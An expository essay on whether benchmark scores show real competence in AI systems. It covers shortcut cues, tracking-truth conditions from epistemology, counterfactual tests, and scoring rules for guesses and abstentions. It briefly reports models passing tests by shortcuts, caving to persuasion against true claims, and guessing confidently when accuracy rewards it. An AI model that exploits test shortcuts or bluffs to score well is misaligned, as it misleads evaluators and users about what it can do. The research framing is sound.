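Developers commonly look for questions with such cues by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when the image was absent and the model wasn't told, so the method probably misses some of these questions. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% when only the remaining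 questions were counted.

That drop exaggerates the problem. MicroVQA questions have five options, so 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing. The method removes every question that a model answered correctly from the text alone, including by luck, and keeps those it answered wrongly. A model that combines the text with the image will then do badly, because the text leads it to wrong answers. The cleaned benchmark may still be useful for comparing the three models, which is the only use Asadi and colleagues recommend.

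A model that can answer correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who could guess a diagnosis from the patient's history may still look at the scan. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is only a proxy, because the output alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so it also looks for signs inside the model.

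### Answering without the question

Models can also answer many multiple-choice questions when they see only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it could work out that the question is probably about recycling and that the can is the one to recycle.

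*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models given only the answer options, without the questions. The models sometimes picked the odd one out, which is plainly a shortcut, and sometimes reconstructed the question, which takes real knowledge of the subject. A high score without the questions therefore does not prove that a model or a test is faulty. When there is a fault, it is sometimes easy to repair. In one case, an option differed in kind from the others, and the models' success disappeared once the researchers corrected it.

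BenchMarker, a toolkit for finding flawed questions, uses a stricter criterion. Three models are shown only the answer options, and each chooses an answer and guesses what the question was. The toolkit flags the question if the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. This avoids flagging questions that a model has reconstructed by reasoning, but it would also miss those that a model remembers from its training.

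The distinction between the two strategies matters less to someone who wants to use the system. A patient with chest pain doesn't come with a list of four diagnoses that includes the correct one, so a doctor can't rely on the system's ability to infer a question from its options, however much knowledge that takes.

### Right answers and wrong rules

Another approach is to ask the model how it got its answer. Beger and colleagues had three models produce a grid and state a rule for each of 480 ConceptARC items. They then sorted the rules by hand into those the puzzles' designers intended, those that fit the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit. With digits as input and access to programming tools, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with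 about 7% of people's correct grids.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People saw coloured pictures, and they too might have used the order of the digits if they had seen digits. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules behind correct grids, and excluding those raises the human figure to about 9%. A stated rule also may not be the one the model used. The grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a model could also make up a rule to fit a grid it had reached in another way.

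Changing the puzzles avoids this last problem. Beger and colleagues took ARC-AGI-1, a related and harder set of puzzles, and replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, while keeping the shapes and rules the same. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. A system that reasons only about the shapes should lose no accuracy. Some of the drop may come from difficulty reading unusual rows of symbols, but at least part of the original score seems to have depended on the digits.

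Accuracy can also understate how well a system grasps the rules. When o3 received the grids as pictures, it got only 29.2% of them right, although it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often understood what to do and then drew the grid incorrectly.

Another way to detect a wrong rule is to try it on more cases. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of all grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

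The criterion behind the 23% is strict. A system that always had the right rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would solve all ten only 60% of the time. But if Qwen's errors were spread at random over all the puzzles, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of them. Most likely, it had the right rule for some puzzles and a partly right one for many others. An average of 63.5% doesn't distinguish this from having every rule and applying it unreliably.

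More examples help rule out wrong rules. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it completed all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples it did so for 58.3%. The extra examples also gave the network more training, so ruling out wrong rules may not explain all of the improvement.

### The argument from success

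With so many possible shortcuts, why take a high score as evidence of competence at all? The best answer comes from the philosophy of science. In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, discuss a version for AI by Rowbottom and colleagues. Let *S* mean that a model is successful and *R* that it has captured the real features of its subject that matter to the task. Leaving out one term, the argument is:

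1. *P*(*S* | *R*) is high.
2. *P*(*S* | not *R*) is low.
3. Therefore *P*(*R* | *S*) is high.

The first premise is plausible, but shortcuts can make the second false, depending on the test. It is false for ReXVQA, because a model that has never seen an X-ray can succeed. Even if a successful model must have detected something real, that could be the wording of exam questions or the medical devices in the Covid images, rather than what the model's users want it to detect.

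Pizzochero and Ratti illustrate the problem with a small experiment. They trained an image network on tissue slides from one Dutch hospital to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cancerous patch of tissue higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

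The lower figure is the better evidence. Suppose that technicians at the first hospital stained the cancerous slides slightly darker. A network that relied on the stain would then do as well on that hospital's held-out slides as one that had learned to recognise cancer, but would probably fail at the second hospital. Success on unseen data that closely resembles the training data therefore doesn't show which of the two a network has learned, but success after the staining changes is evidence against reliance on the stain.

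Pizzochero and Ratti think that even this success is unsurprising, because training selected the network for certain patterns and it succeeds where those patterns recur. Using the network's own representations, they measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each patch from the second hospital and the ten training patches most similar to it. The median distance was 0.11 for patches that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for its errors. So the network tended to do better on patches that resembled its training data.

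Training explains why a network uses certain patterns to identify cancer, but not why the same patterns work at a hospital that had no part in the training. The obvious explanation is that the patterns are related to cancer, but the two hospitals might instead share some other feature, such as the same model of scanner, that happens to go with cancer in both. Testing under new conditions therefore rules out only the shortcuts that those conditions disrupt.

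Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even perfect success could not settle how a system works. They discuss scientists who use a model to learn how a natural process works. Researchers establish a model's reliability by comparing its outputs with real outcomes. That comparison leaves out what caused the outcomes, so a perfect match can't show whether the model reaches them the way nature does.

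A program can sum the numbers from 1 to *n* by adding them one at a time or by calculating *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both methods give the same answer for every *n*, so testing the answers can't show which method a program uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that an explanation which reproduces all of a neural network's outputs may still describe a different algorithm from the one the network uses.

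Oh and Jin accept that tracking outcomes is enough for prediction. Someone who only wants the sum can use either program, and a doctor could use a system that was right about every possible patient without caring how it worked. But no test covers every possible patient, so doctors have reason to care about the method, which determines what the system will do with untested patients.

### How much a pass is worth

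How strongly does a good result support competence? Suppose that there are two hypotheses: the system is competent (*C*), or it relies on a particular shortcut (*K*). A pass means reaching some score fixed in advance. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{pass})}{P(K \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(K)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid C)}{P(\text{pass} \mid K)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a pass is on each hypothesis. If a competent system would pass 95% of the time and a shortcut system 60%, the ratio is 95/60, or about 1.58. A pass would then raise a 50% prior probability of competence to only about 61% (1.58/2.58). If the shortcut system would pass just 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and a pass would raise the same prior to 95% (19/20).

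| | Shortcut often works | Shortcut rarely works |
|---|---|---|
| Competent system passes | 95% | 95% |
| Shortcut system passes | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio for a pass | 1.58 | 19 |
| Competence after a pass, starting from 50% | 61% | 95% |
| Competence after a pass, starting from 10% | 15% | 68% |
| Competence after a fail, starting from 50% | 11% | 5% |

The competent system does equally well on both tests, but the second is more informative because the shortcut system fails it. Even if a competent system were certain to pass the first test, a pass would raise the probability that the system is competent from 50% to only 62.5%. Developers who want stronger evidence should therefore look for tests that shortcut systems fail.

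Five independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.58, would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%. But passes on similar questions aren't independent, because a system whose shortcut worked the first time will probably pass again. The ratio therefore falls towards 1 after the first pass.

Experiments that withhold images or questions help to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a system relying only on a shortcut would pass. Asadi and colleagues in effect built such a system and tested it on ReXVQA. It beat the leading models, so it could reach any pass mark that they reached. The likelihood ratio of a pass on ReXVQA is therefore close to 1, and a high score should hardly change anyone's opinion of whether a model can read X-rays.

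The starting odds also matter, and they are missing from the argument from success as set out above. With a ratio of 19, someone who initially gave competence a 10% chance should raise that to 68%. The full argument also includes how often models succeed, which we can use to work out a starting point. If competent systems pass 95% of the time, shortcut systems pass 5% of the time, and half of all comparable systems pass, then half of all comparable systems must be competent. For most benchmarks nobody knows the first two figures, so even odds are just a convenient assumption.

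Changing a test's conditions can also make it harder for competent systems. GPT-5.2 may have had trouble just reading the symbols that replaced the digits. Suppose a competent system would pass the changed test only 70% of the time, and a system relying on a shortcut 5% of the time. A pass is still strong evidence of competence, raising its probability from 50% to 93%. A failure lowers the probability to 24%, but would lower it to 5% if competent systems nearly always passed. Researchers should therefore check whether the change created some other difficulty before concluding from a failure that a system relied on a shortcut.

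The calculation also assumes that competence and one shortcut are the only possibilities. A system may be competent on some questions and use shortcuts on others, as Qwen probably did with its puzzles. It may also use a cue that nobody has thought of. If researchers change the staining and the system still passes, they can be fairly confident that it doesn't rely on the stain, but it may still rely on the scanner.

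## Testing whether answers follow the facts

Researchers can ask directly whether an answer depends on the fact it is about, instead of removing suspected cues one at a time. Suppose a system reads the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia and answers "pneumonia". Researchers would ask whether it would have answered differently if her lungs had been clear. An accuracy score can't show this, because it is based only on the system's answer about her actual condition.

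Philosophers have long asked the same question about people, because a belief can be true by luck. Bertrand Russell's example was a stopped clock. Someone who looks at it at the right moment will believe the right time. She has a good reason to, since clocks are usually right, but she doesn't know what time it is.

### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, gives four conditions for a person *S* to know a claim *p*:

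1. *p* is true.
2. *S* believes that *p*.
3. If *p* were not true, *S* would not believe that *p*.
4. If *p* were true, *S* would believe that *p*.

Nozick says that a true belief "tracks the truth" when it meets conditions 3 and 4. Condition 3 is called the sensitivity condition. In medicine, "sensitivity" means something else, the share of ill patients that a test detects. A belief based on the stopped clock fails condition 3, because a person who saw the clock showing 8:14 would have believed it was 8:14 even if it had not been.

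Nozick uses an example from Gilbert Harman to explain why condition 4 is needed even though *p* is true and *S* already believes it. A dictator is killed and the newspapers report it, but then every newspaper falsely denies the story. One man misses the denials and still believes the truth. He meets condition 3, because without the killing there would have been no report for him to believe. But he fails condition 4, because he would have given up his belief if he had seen a later edition, as everyone else did. Nozick therefore doesn't count his belief as knowledge.

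Both conditions concern only the situations closest to the actual one, and both hold the method fixed. Suppose a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her that he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because if she had looked at him when he was ill, she would have noticed. Likewise, if an AI system looks up one answer and produces the next from memory, comparing the two doesn't test either method.

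We can apply the conditions to AI systems without deciding whether they have beliefs, by replacing "believes" with "answers". A correct answer on a benchmark with an accurate answer key then meets conditions 1 and 2. Conditions 3 and 4 are about what the system would have answered in other situations, so to test them, someone has to create or find those situations.

### Could the answer easily have been wrong?

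Most epistemologists now reject the sensitivity condition, mainly because of how it handles far-fetched possibilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. George can see his hands and would have noticed if he had lost them, so his belief that he has hands meets the condition. But his belief that no demon has taken his hands and is deceiving him fails it, because he would still believe this if a demon had. The condition therefore implies that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon, which is very odd.

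Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard instead defend a safety condition: a belief amounts to knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Testing for safety means checking whether the belief is true in similar situations where the person holds it, whereas testing for sensitivity means checking whether she would still hold it if it were false. George's belief that there is no demon is safe as long as there could not easily have been one. The belief based on the stopped clock fails this test too, because the same glance a minute later would have produced a false belief.

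The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that Williamson allows no false beliefs in any close (similar) situation, while Pritchard allows a few in those that are not very close. Nobody has a precise measure of closeness. Anyone who tests an AI system for safety in this sense therefore has to say which changes the system should withstand, and the result may depend on that choice.

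Mathematics is a problem for both conditions. In an example from *Global Safety*, Paige works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, produces random numbers, and it happens to show 156. The sensitivity condition can't be usefully applied, because there is no situation in which 12 × 13 is not 156. Her belief automatically passes the safety condition because it could never have been false, yet she clearly doesn't know the answer.

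The usual solution is to test the method on similar problems. If Paige had entered 12 × 14, the calculator would almost certainly have given her a false belief. Researchers can likewise change the numbers in a mathematics question and check whether a model's answer is still correct.

Some ordinary facts need the same treatment. *Global Safety* describes Fred, who is colour-blind and believes that the frog in front of him is green. Every frog in his region is green, so he could not easily have been wrong, but he would make mistakes about red things. Which related beliefs the test should include is disputed. A child who can multiply but can't do calculus still knows that 12 × 13 is 156, so *Global Safety* proposes limiting the test to beliefs that the person could have reached in the same inquiry.

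### Accuracy without tracking

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill. One system always answers "healthy". Another, a screening system, finds 18 of the ill patients but wrongly flags 58 healthy ones.

| | Always answers "healthy" | Screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 0 of 980 | 58 of 980 |
| Correct answers | 980 | 940 |
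| Accuracy | 98% | 94% |

The system that always answers "healthy" is more accurate, but its answers have nothing to do with the patients. It is right about each of the 980 healthy people and would have said the same if they had been ill. A simple way to measure the difference is to compare how often a system answers "ill" about ill and healthy patients:

$$D = P(\text{"ill"} \mid \text{ill}) - P(\text{"ill"} \mid \text{healthy})$$

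*D* is 0 for the system that always answers "healthy" and 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 for the screening system. If half of the patients had been ill and the detection rates had stayed the same, the first system's accuracy would have fallen to 50%, while the screening system's would have been about 92%.

This doesn't make the screening system better for every purpose. Only 18 of its 76 flags are correct, so a doctor who believed a flag without a further test would usually be wrong. Compared with the other system, it misses 18 fewer illnesses but raises 58 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing an illness is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

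A high *D* doesn't prove that the screening system tracks illness, either. *D* compares different patients, while Nozick's condition is about what the system would have said about the same patient if their health had been different. Suppose the system finds ill patients by recognising the portable scanner used on their ward. If one of them had been healthy but on the same ward, the system would still have answered "ill". To rule this out, researchers have to change whether the patient is ill and keep everything else the same.

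### When a reliable model doesn't give knowledge

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, also discusses a disease that affects 2% of patients. A model that rarely detects it will nearly always be right, even if its answers have little connection to who is ill. He uses such cases to argue that reliability is not enough for trust:

1. To trust a model is to accept its output as true without looking further.
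2. People should do that only if they are in a position to know that the output is true.
3. They can know this only if the output could not easily have been wrong.
4. A model can be right most of the time without meeting that condition.
5. So a reliable model may still not deserve trust.

Vandenburgh supports this with a well-known legal example. A bus causes a crash in a city where Blue Bus runs 80% of the buses. Blaming Blue Bus would be right four times out of five, but the company's market share is not evidence about this crash, and a court should not punish the company because of it. He argues that some model outputs are similar. The Covid detectors discussed earlier relied partly on features such as the space above a patient's shoulders, which depends on how the patient was positioned.

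On his account, a model's output is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the model would give the same output. Comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't show which situations are similar. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel may change, although the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a Covid patient's, the pixels are identical to those of a real case, but the situation is very different.

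Whether an output is safe also depends on where people use the model. Suppose a detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses may be safe in a hospital that never sees SARS. But even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe in a hospital with many SARS patients, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same diagnosis.

Safety doesn't require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. In Vandenburgh's example, *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and a model has to report *x*. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. The calculation uses *y*, which is irrelevant, but the model is right in all four cases.

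Reliabilists reply that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, so a strange feature in a model's reasoning matters only if it causes mistakes. Fred Dretske asked what an animal with a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs would gain from also having a justification for them. Similarly, if a detector has been right about 99% of a hospital's patients for years, it is hard to say how the next patient would benefit from the detector also being right for the right reason. Reliabilists can also question Vandenburgh's second premise, since doctors often act on probabilities, for example when they start antibiotics before the laboratory result arrives.

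Much of the disagreement disappears once reliabilists specify where they count errors. The detector that confuses SARS with Covid has a high error rate in the hospital with many SARS patients, so reliabilists would reject it there too. The remaining disagreement is about errors that could happen but don't. Vandenburgh describes a model that identifies gulls by the water behind them. It could be very reliable, but he calls it unsafe because it would mistake a warbler on the same water for a gull.

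This is hard to reconcile with his view that deliberate attacks on a model are too remote to matter unless someone is likely to attempt them. If warblers hardly ever appear on water, that case should be too remote to matter as well. So the reliabilist has the better case in a stable setting with a long record of checked results. Safety matters more when conditions may change or nobody has measured the error rate locally, as is usual for someone buying a new system.

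### Changing the facts

One way to test condition 3 is to change the fact, keep the wording as close as possible, and see whether the answer changes. *ReverseMath* (2026) did this by reversing mathematics problems so that models had to find a different quantity. Models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly worked out −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then gave the false equation 100 − |−1| = 20.

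The objection to a negative length was reasonable, and the altered problem may have been a poor one. But 100 − 1 is 99, so the 20 must have come from somewhere else. It may have come from memory of the original problem, or from the new question, since a reversed problem usually includes the old answer as a given. *ReverseMath* found fewer repetitions of the original answer on newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have seen in training. This supports the memory explanation, although newer benchmarks also differ in other ways.

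*MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, gave models examples that followed the altered rules, and asked them to solve new problems in the same way. Larger models such as Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted, but they still gave the standard answer more often than chance would explain. Smaller models did so even after many examples. These models are now old, and the test measures whether a model follows the rules it is given. That is not quite the same as tracking the truth, because ordinary arithmetic remains true whatever rules the examples follow.

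For many uses, though, people need a model to follow the information it is given. A doctor wants an answer based on the patient's notes, even where they differ from the typical case. *MemoReason* (2026) tested whether models reason from the supplied information by replacing real facts with fictitious ones in ten versions of each question. If a model's answers depended only on the supplied facts, the replacement should not change its average accuracy.

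Some answers will change from right to wrong by chance, so the study also counted changes in the other direction. The forward flip rate *f* is the share of correct answers to the real version that become wrong in the fictitious one. The mirror flip rate *m* is the share of correct answers to the fictitious version whose real counterpart the model got wrong. Since both rates involve the same pairs of correct answers,

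$$\frac{\text{accuracy with fictitious facts}}{\text{accuracy with real facts}} = \frac{1-f}{1-m}$$

| Model | Forward flips | Mirror flips | Implied relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B-Think | 16.9% | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.6% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.5% |

The forward rate was higher for all nine models, and for seven of them, not including Gemma, the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance. So real facts helped these models, probably because the models had memorized them. But the effect was small. Most correct answers stayed correct when the facts changed, as we would expect if the models were mainly using the information they were given.

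### Changing the wording or the conversation

Researchers can also test condition 4 by keeping the fact and changing everything else, as in the rewritten MMLU questions discussed earlier. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on rewritten questions from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Both models were less accurate on the rewritten questions. They are small and old, so the result is only weak evidence about current systems.

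A drop in accuracy when questions are reworded may only mean that the new wording is less clear, as with the MMLU questions. A steady score is also inconclusive, because the system that always answers "healthy" would give the same answer however a doctor phrased the question. Wording tests are therefore informative only alongside tests that change the facts.

User pressure also changes the conversation without changing the facts. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) tested whether models would maintain well-established claims in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics during a conversation designed to make them abandon those claims. Some arguments tried to weaken the model's confidence in its own knowledge by urging it to admit that its convictions were just weights derived from training data. All eight models tested in autumn 2025 gave in.

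These models resemble the people in Harman's story, who believed the truth until the newspapers denied it. But a model failed if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgment in even one qualifying case, so we can't tell from the result how often models do either. Most users don't try to talk a model out of basic biology, and if such conversations are rare, Vandenburgh's argument about deliberate attacks applies to them too. The result matters more for a patient who is convinced of a wrong diagnosis and keeps arguing for it.

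### New facts and surprising truths

Facts newer than a model's training data provide another test, because the model can't have memorised them. *AlgoBench* (2026) sorted programming problems by year of publication. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of those from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024, the year of its release. *AlgoBench* attributes the gap to memorisation, which probably explains part of it, but the newer problems may also have been harder.

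Evaluators should distinguish problems that contain everything needed to solve them from questions about recent events. A competent programmer can solve a puzzle written yesterday, but nobody can work out yesterday's election result by reasoning. A model without access to news can only guess or decline to answer. Failing such a question is not evidence about the model's ability to reason, but it does show that the model's answers can't follow events after its training.

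In most test questions the true answer is also the plausible one, so a system could do well by choosing whatever sounds right. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models claims that were obviously true, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or obviously false, each with the correct label. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A system that judged these claims by how they sound would get nearly all of them wrong, so the test is much better than an ordinary quiz at distinguishing systems that choose what is true from those that choose what sounds true.

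Wen and colleagues tested saved versions of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus from different points in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The models switched suddenly between answering according to truth and answering according to plausibility, rather than improving steadily, while their scores on ten common datasets remained stable. Two versions of a model can therefore have similar benchmark scores but use very different strategies. In a related test, the answers to the example sums are 1, 2, 3, and the model has to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. OLMo3-32B's score on this test went from 81% to 0% and back to 81.7% within a short stretch of training.

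The labelled examples fit two rules equally well, "say whether the claim is true" and "say whether it sounds true". A model that followed the second rule may have had the information needed to follow the first but misunderstood the task. The models also had not yet been through the later training that teaches them to answer questions, so finished products may not show the same swings.

### Can predicting text lead to truth-tracking?

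Some philosophers think that language models could not track the truth even in principle. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, discusses a version of this view from Hicks and colleagues (2024), who argue that systems like ChatGPT are indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues borrow Harry Frankfurt's account of "bullshit", in which a liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is.

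In a related argument, Murray Shanahan claimed in 2022 that a basic language model only predicts which words are likely to follow other words, so nothing inside it can be sensitive to whether those words are true. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender and colleagues likewise described a language model as stitching together bits of text without any model of the world.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but true beliefs about the companies she invests in will help her make more of it. Likewise, a model may predict the next word better if it distinguishes true claims from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about evolution in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Evolution selected our ancestors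 for reproducing rather than for knowing things, but we still track the truth in some areas.

The reply defeats the argument that prediction rules out truth-tracking. It doesn't establish that any model tracks the truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that it does. They point out that in some circumstances there is little pressure towards true beliefs, and they treat the question as largely empirical. (Their own attempts to find a representation of truth inside a model, using tools called probes, failed.)

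We can expect a model trained to predict text to succeed on facts that most writers get right, because representing those facts correctly helps it predict their words. When most writers repeat a misconception, the model will predict their words better by repeating it too, so surprising truths make a good test. Later training pushes a model towards correct answers when it rewards code that passes tests or proofs that a checker accepts, but rewarding answers that people like may teach the model to track their approval.

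Reynolds thinks the main problem is whether the facts can influence the answer at all, and that talk of indifference misses this. Training text contains the results of people's past measurements and corrections, so a model can inherit answers that the facts once helped to shape. He calls this derivative answerability. He distinguishes it from live answerability, which requires a way for a new fact to affect the answer now, such as a search tool, a sensor or a person who checks the output.

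A calibrated instrument and a language model without access to the sample could both report "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead," and the sentence could be true in both cases. The instrument's reading would have been different if the amount of lead had been different. But if the model wrote the sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports, the amount of lead had no effect on what it wrote. No amount of training on past reports would let the model detect the lead in a new sample.

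The distinction explains why a model can be excellent at settled medical knowledge but useless about a patient's current blood pressure. It also explains why a correction may not last. If a user points out a mistake in a chat and the model corrects its answer, the next conversation still starts from the same model, unless the system stores the correction where later conversations can use it.

Reynolds proposes an experiment to test his account. Researchers would give a medical system two kinds of question, some that published guidelines can answer and some that require a new measurement of the patient. Access to records should mainly improve answers to the first kind, and a measuring tool should mainly improve answers to the second. If access to records alone improved both about equally, that would count against his distinction. He has not run the experiment, and he concedes that the predicted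 result would not prove his account, because it would also fit the simpler theory that systems do better when they receive the information a question requires.

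## Scoring guesses, confidence and refusals to answer

A system that doesn't know the answer to a test question can guess or say so. Accuracy gives nothing for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer, but a full point for a lucky guess. A system that always guesses will therefore tend to outscore one that knows just as much and admits when it doesn't know. (The correction for random guessing described earlier doesn't help, because it assumes that every system guesses whenever it lacks the answer.)

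Suppose two systems can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 4 right. The second declines to answer them, which researchers call abstention.

| | Guesses | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong | 36 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 60% |
| Score with one point off per error | 28 | 60 |
| Score with three points off per error | −44 | 60 |

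The guessing system has the higher accuracy, although more than a third of its answers are false. Subtracting a point per error reverses the ranking, as would any penalty above a ninth of a point, because the system made nine wrong guesses for each right one.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining costs nothing. A system with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering, which is more than zero when

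$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of three points, the threshold *t* is 75%, and with nine it is 90%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* article by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, expresses the same rule as a reward. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention *t*. Answering earns *p* on average, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is above *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the abstaining system in the example gets 60 + 40 × 0.75 = 90 points and the guessing system gets 64. These are the scores from the last row of the table on a different scale.

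Plain accuracy sets the confidence threshold *t* at zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can limit its guesses to cases where guessing is harmless.

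### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to see what developers are rewarded for. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, where a judge model marks replies to real users' requests out of ten, but even there guessing may score higher than admitting uncertainty. Under its instructions, a 3 or 4 is for a reply that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 is for a fair reply that contains some invented facts.

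Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. Some less prominent tests list "I don't know" as the right answer to certain questions. But the ten include MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and others whose results developers regularly publish, so they are a reasonable guide to what developers try to improve.

The effect on rankings can be large. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. (OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) had reported a similar contrast.) When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from its readiness to guess. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points and its error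 rate by 55.9 points.

### An experiment on four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy discourages developers from reducing errors. They gave SimpleQA to four leading models from late 2025 and tried a consistency check. Each model answered twice, independently, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained.

The table shows points per 100 questions. In each cell, the first figure is without the check and the second is with it.

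| Model | Accuracy | One point off per error, model not told | One point off per error, model told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The one-point score is the number right minus the number wrong, so readers can calculate the errors from the first two columns of figures. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced wrong answers from 28 to 9 per 100 questions, but it also reduced right answers from 71 to 61. Many users would welcome that change, but a developer competing on accuracy would reject it.

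Stating the rule also changed the models' behavior. When the instructions said to guess if unsure, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5's rose only from 49% to 50%, so the gap between them shrank from 12 points to 4. Most of the apparent difference in knowledge between these two models came from how often they chose to answer.

When the stated penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at three points, and fewer than 90% at nine points. Under the rule, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above those levels. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. It may be, but a model could also have estimated its chances correctly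 and failed to work out from the rule when to decline.

The researchers report improvements under every stated rule, including plain accuracy. For plain accuracy, they used a different method, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The experiment therefore shows that a system that adapts to the stated rule can do well under each one, but it doesn't remove the conflict between abstaining and accuracy.

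### Where invented answers come from

When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong answer, one of them "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Scoring can explain why developers don't remove them through training, but not why models first produce them.

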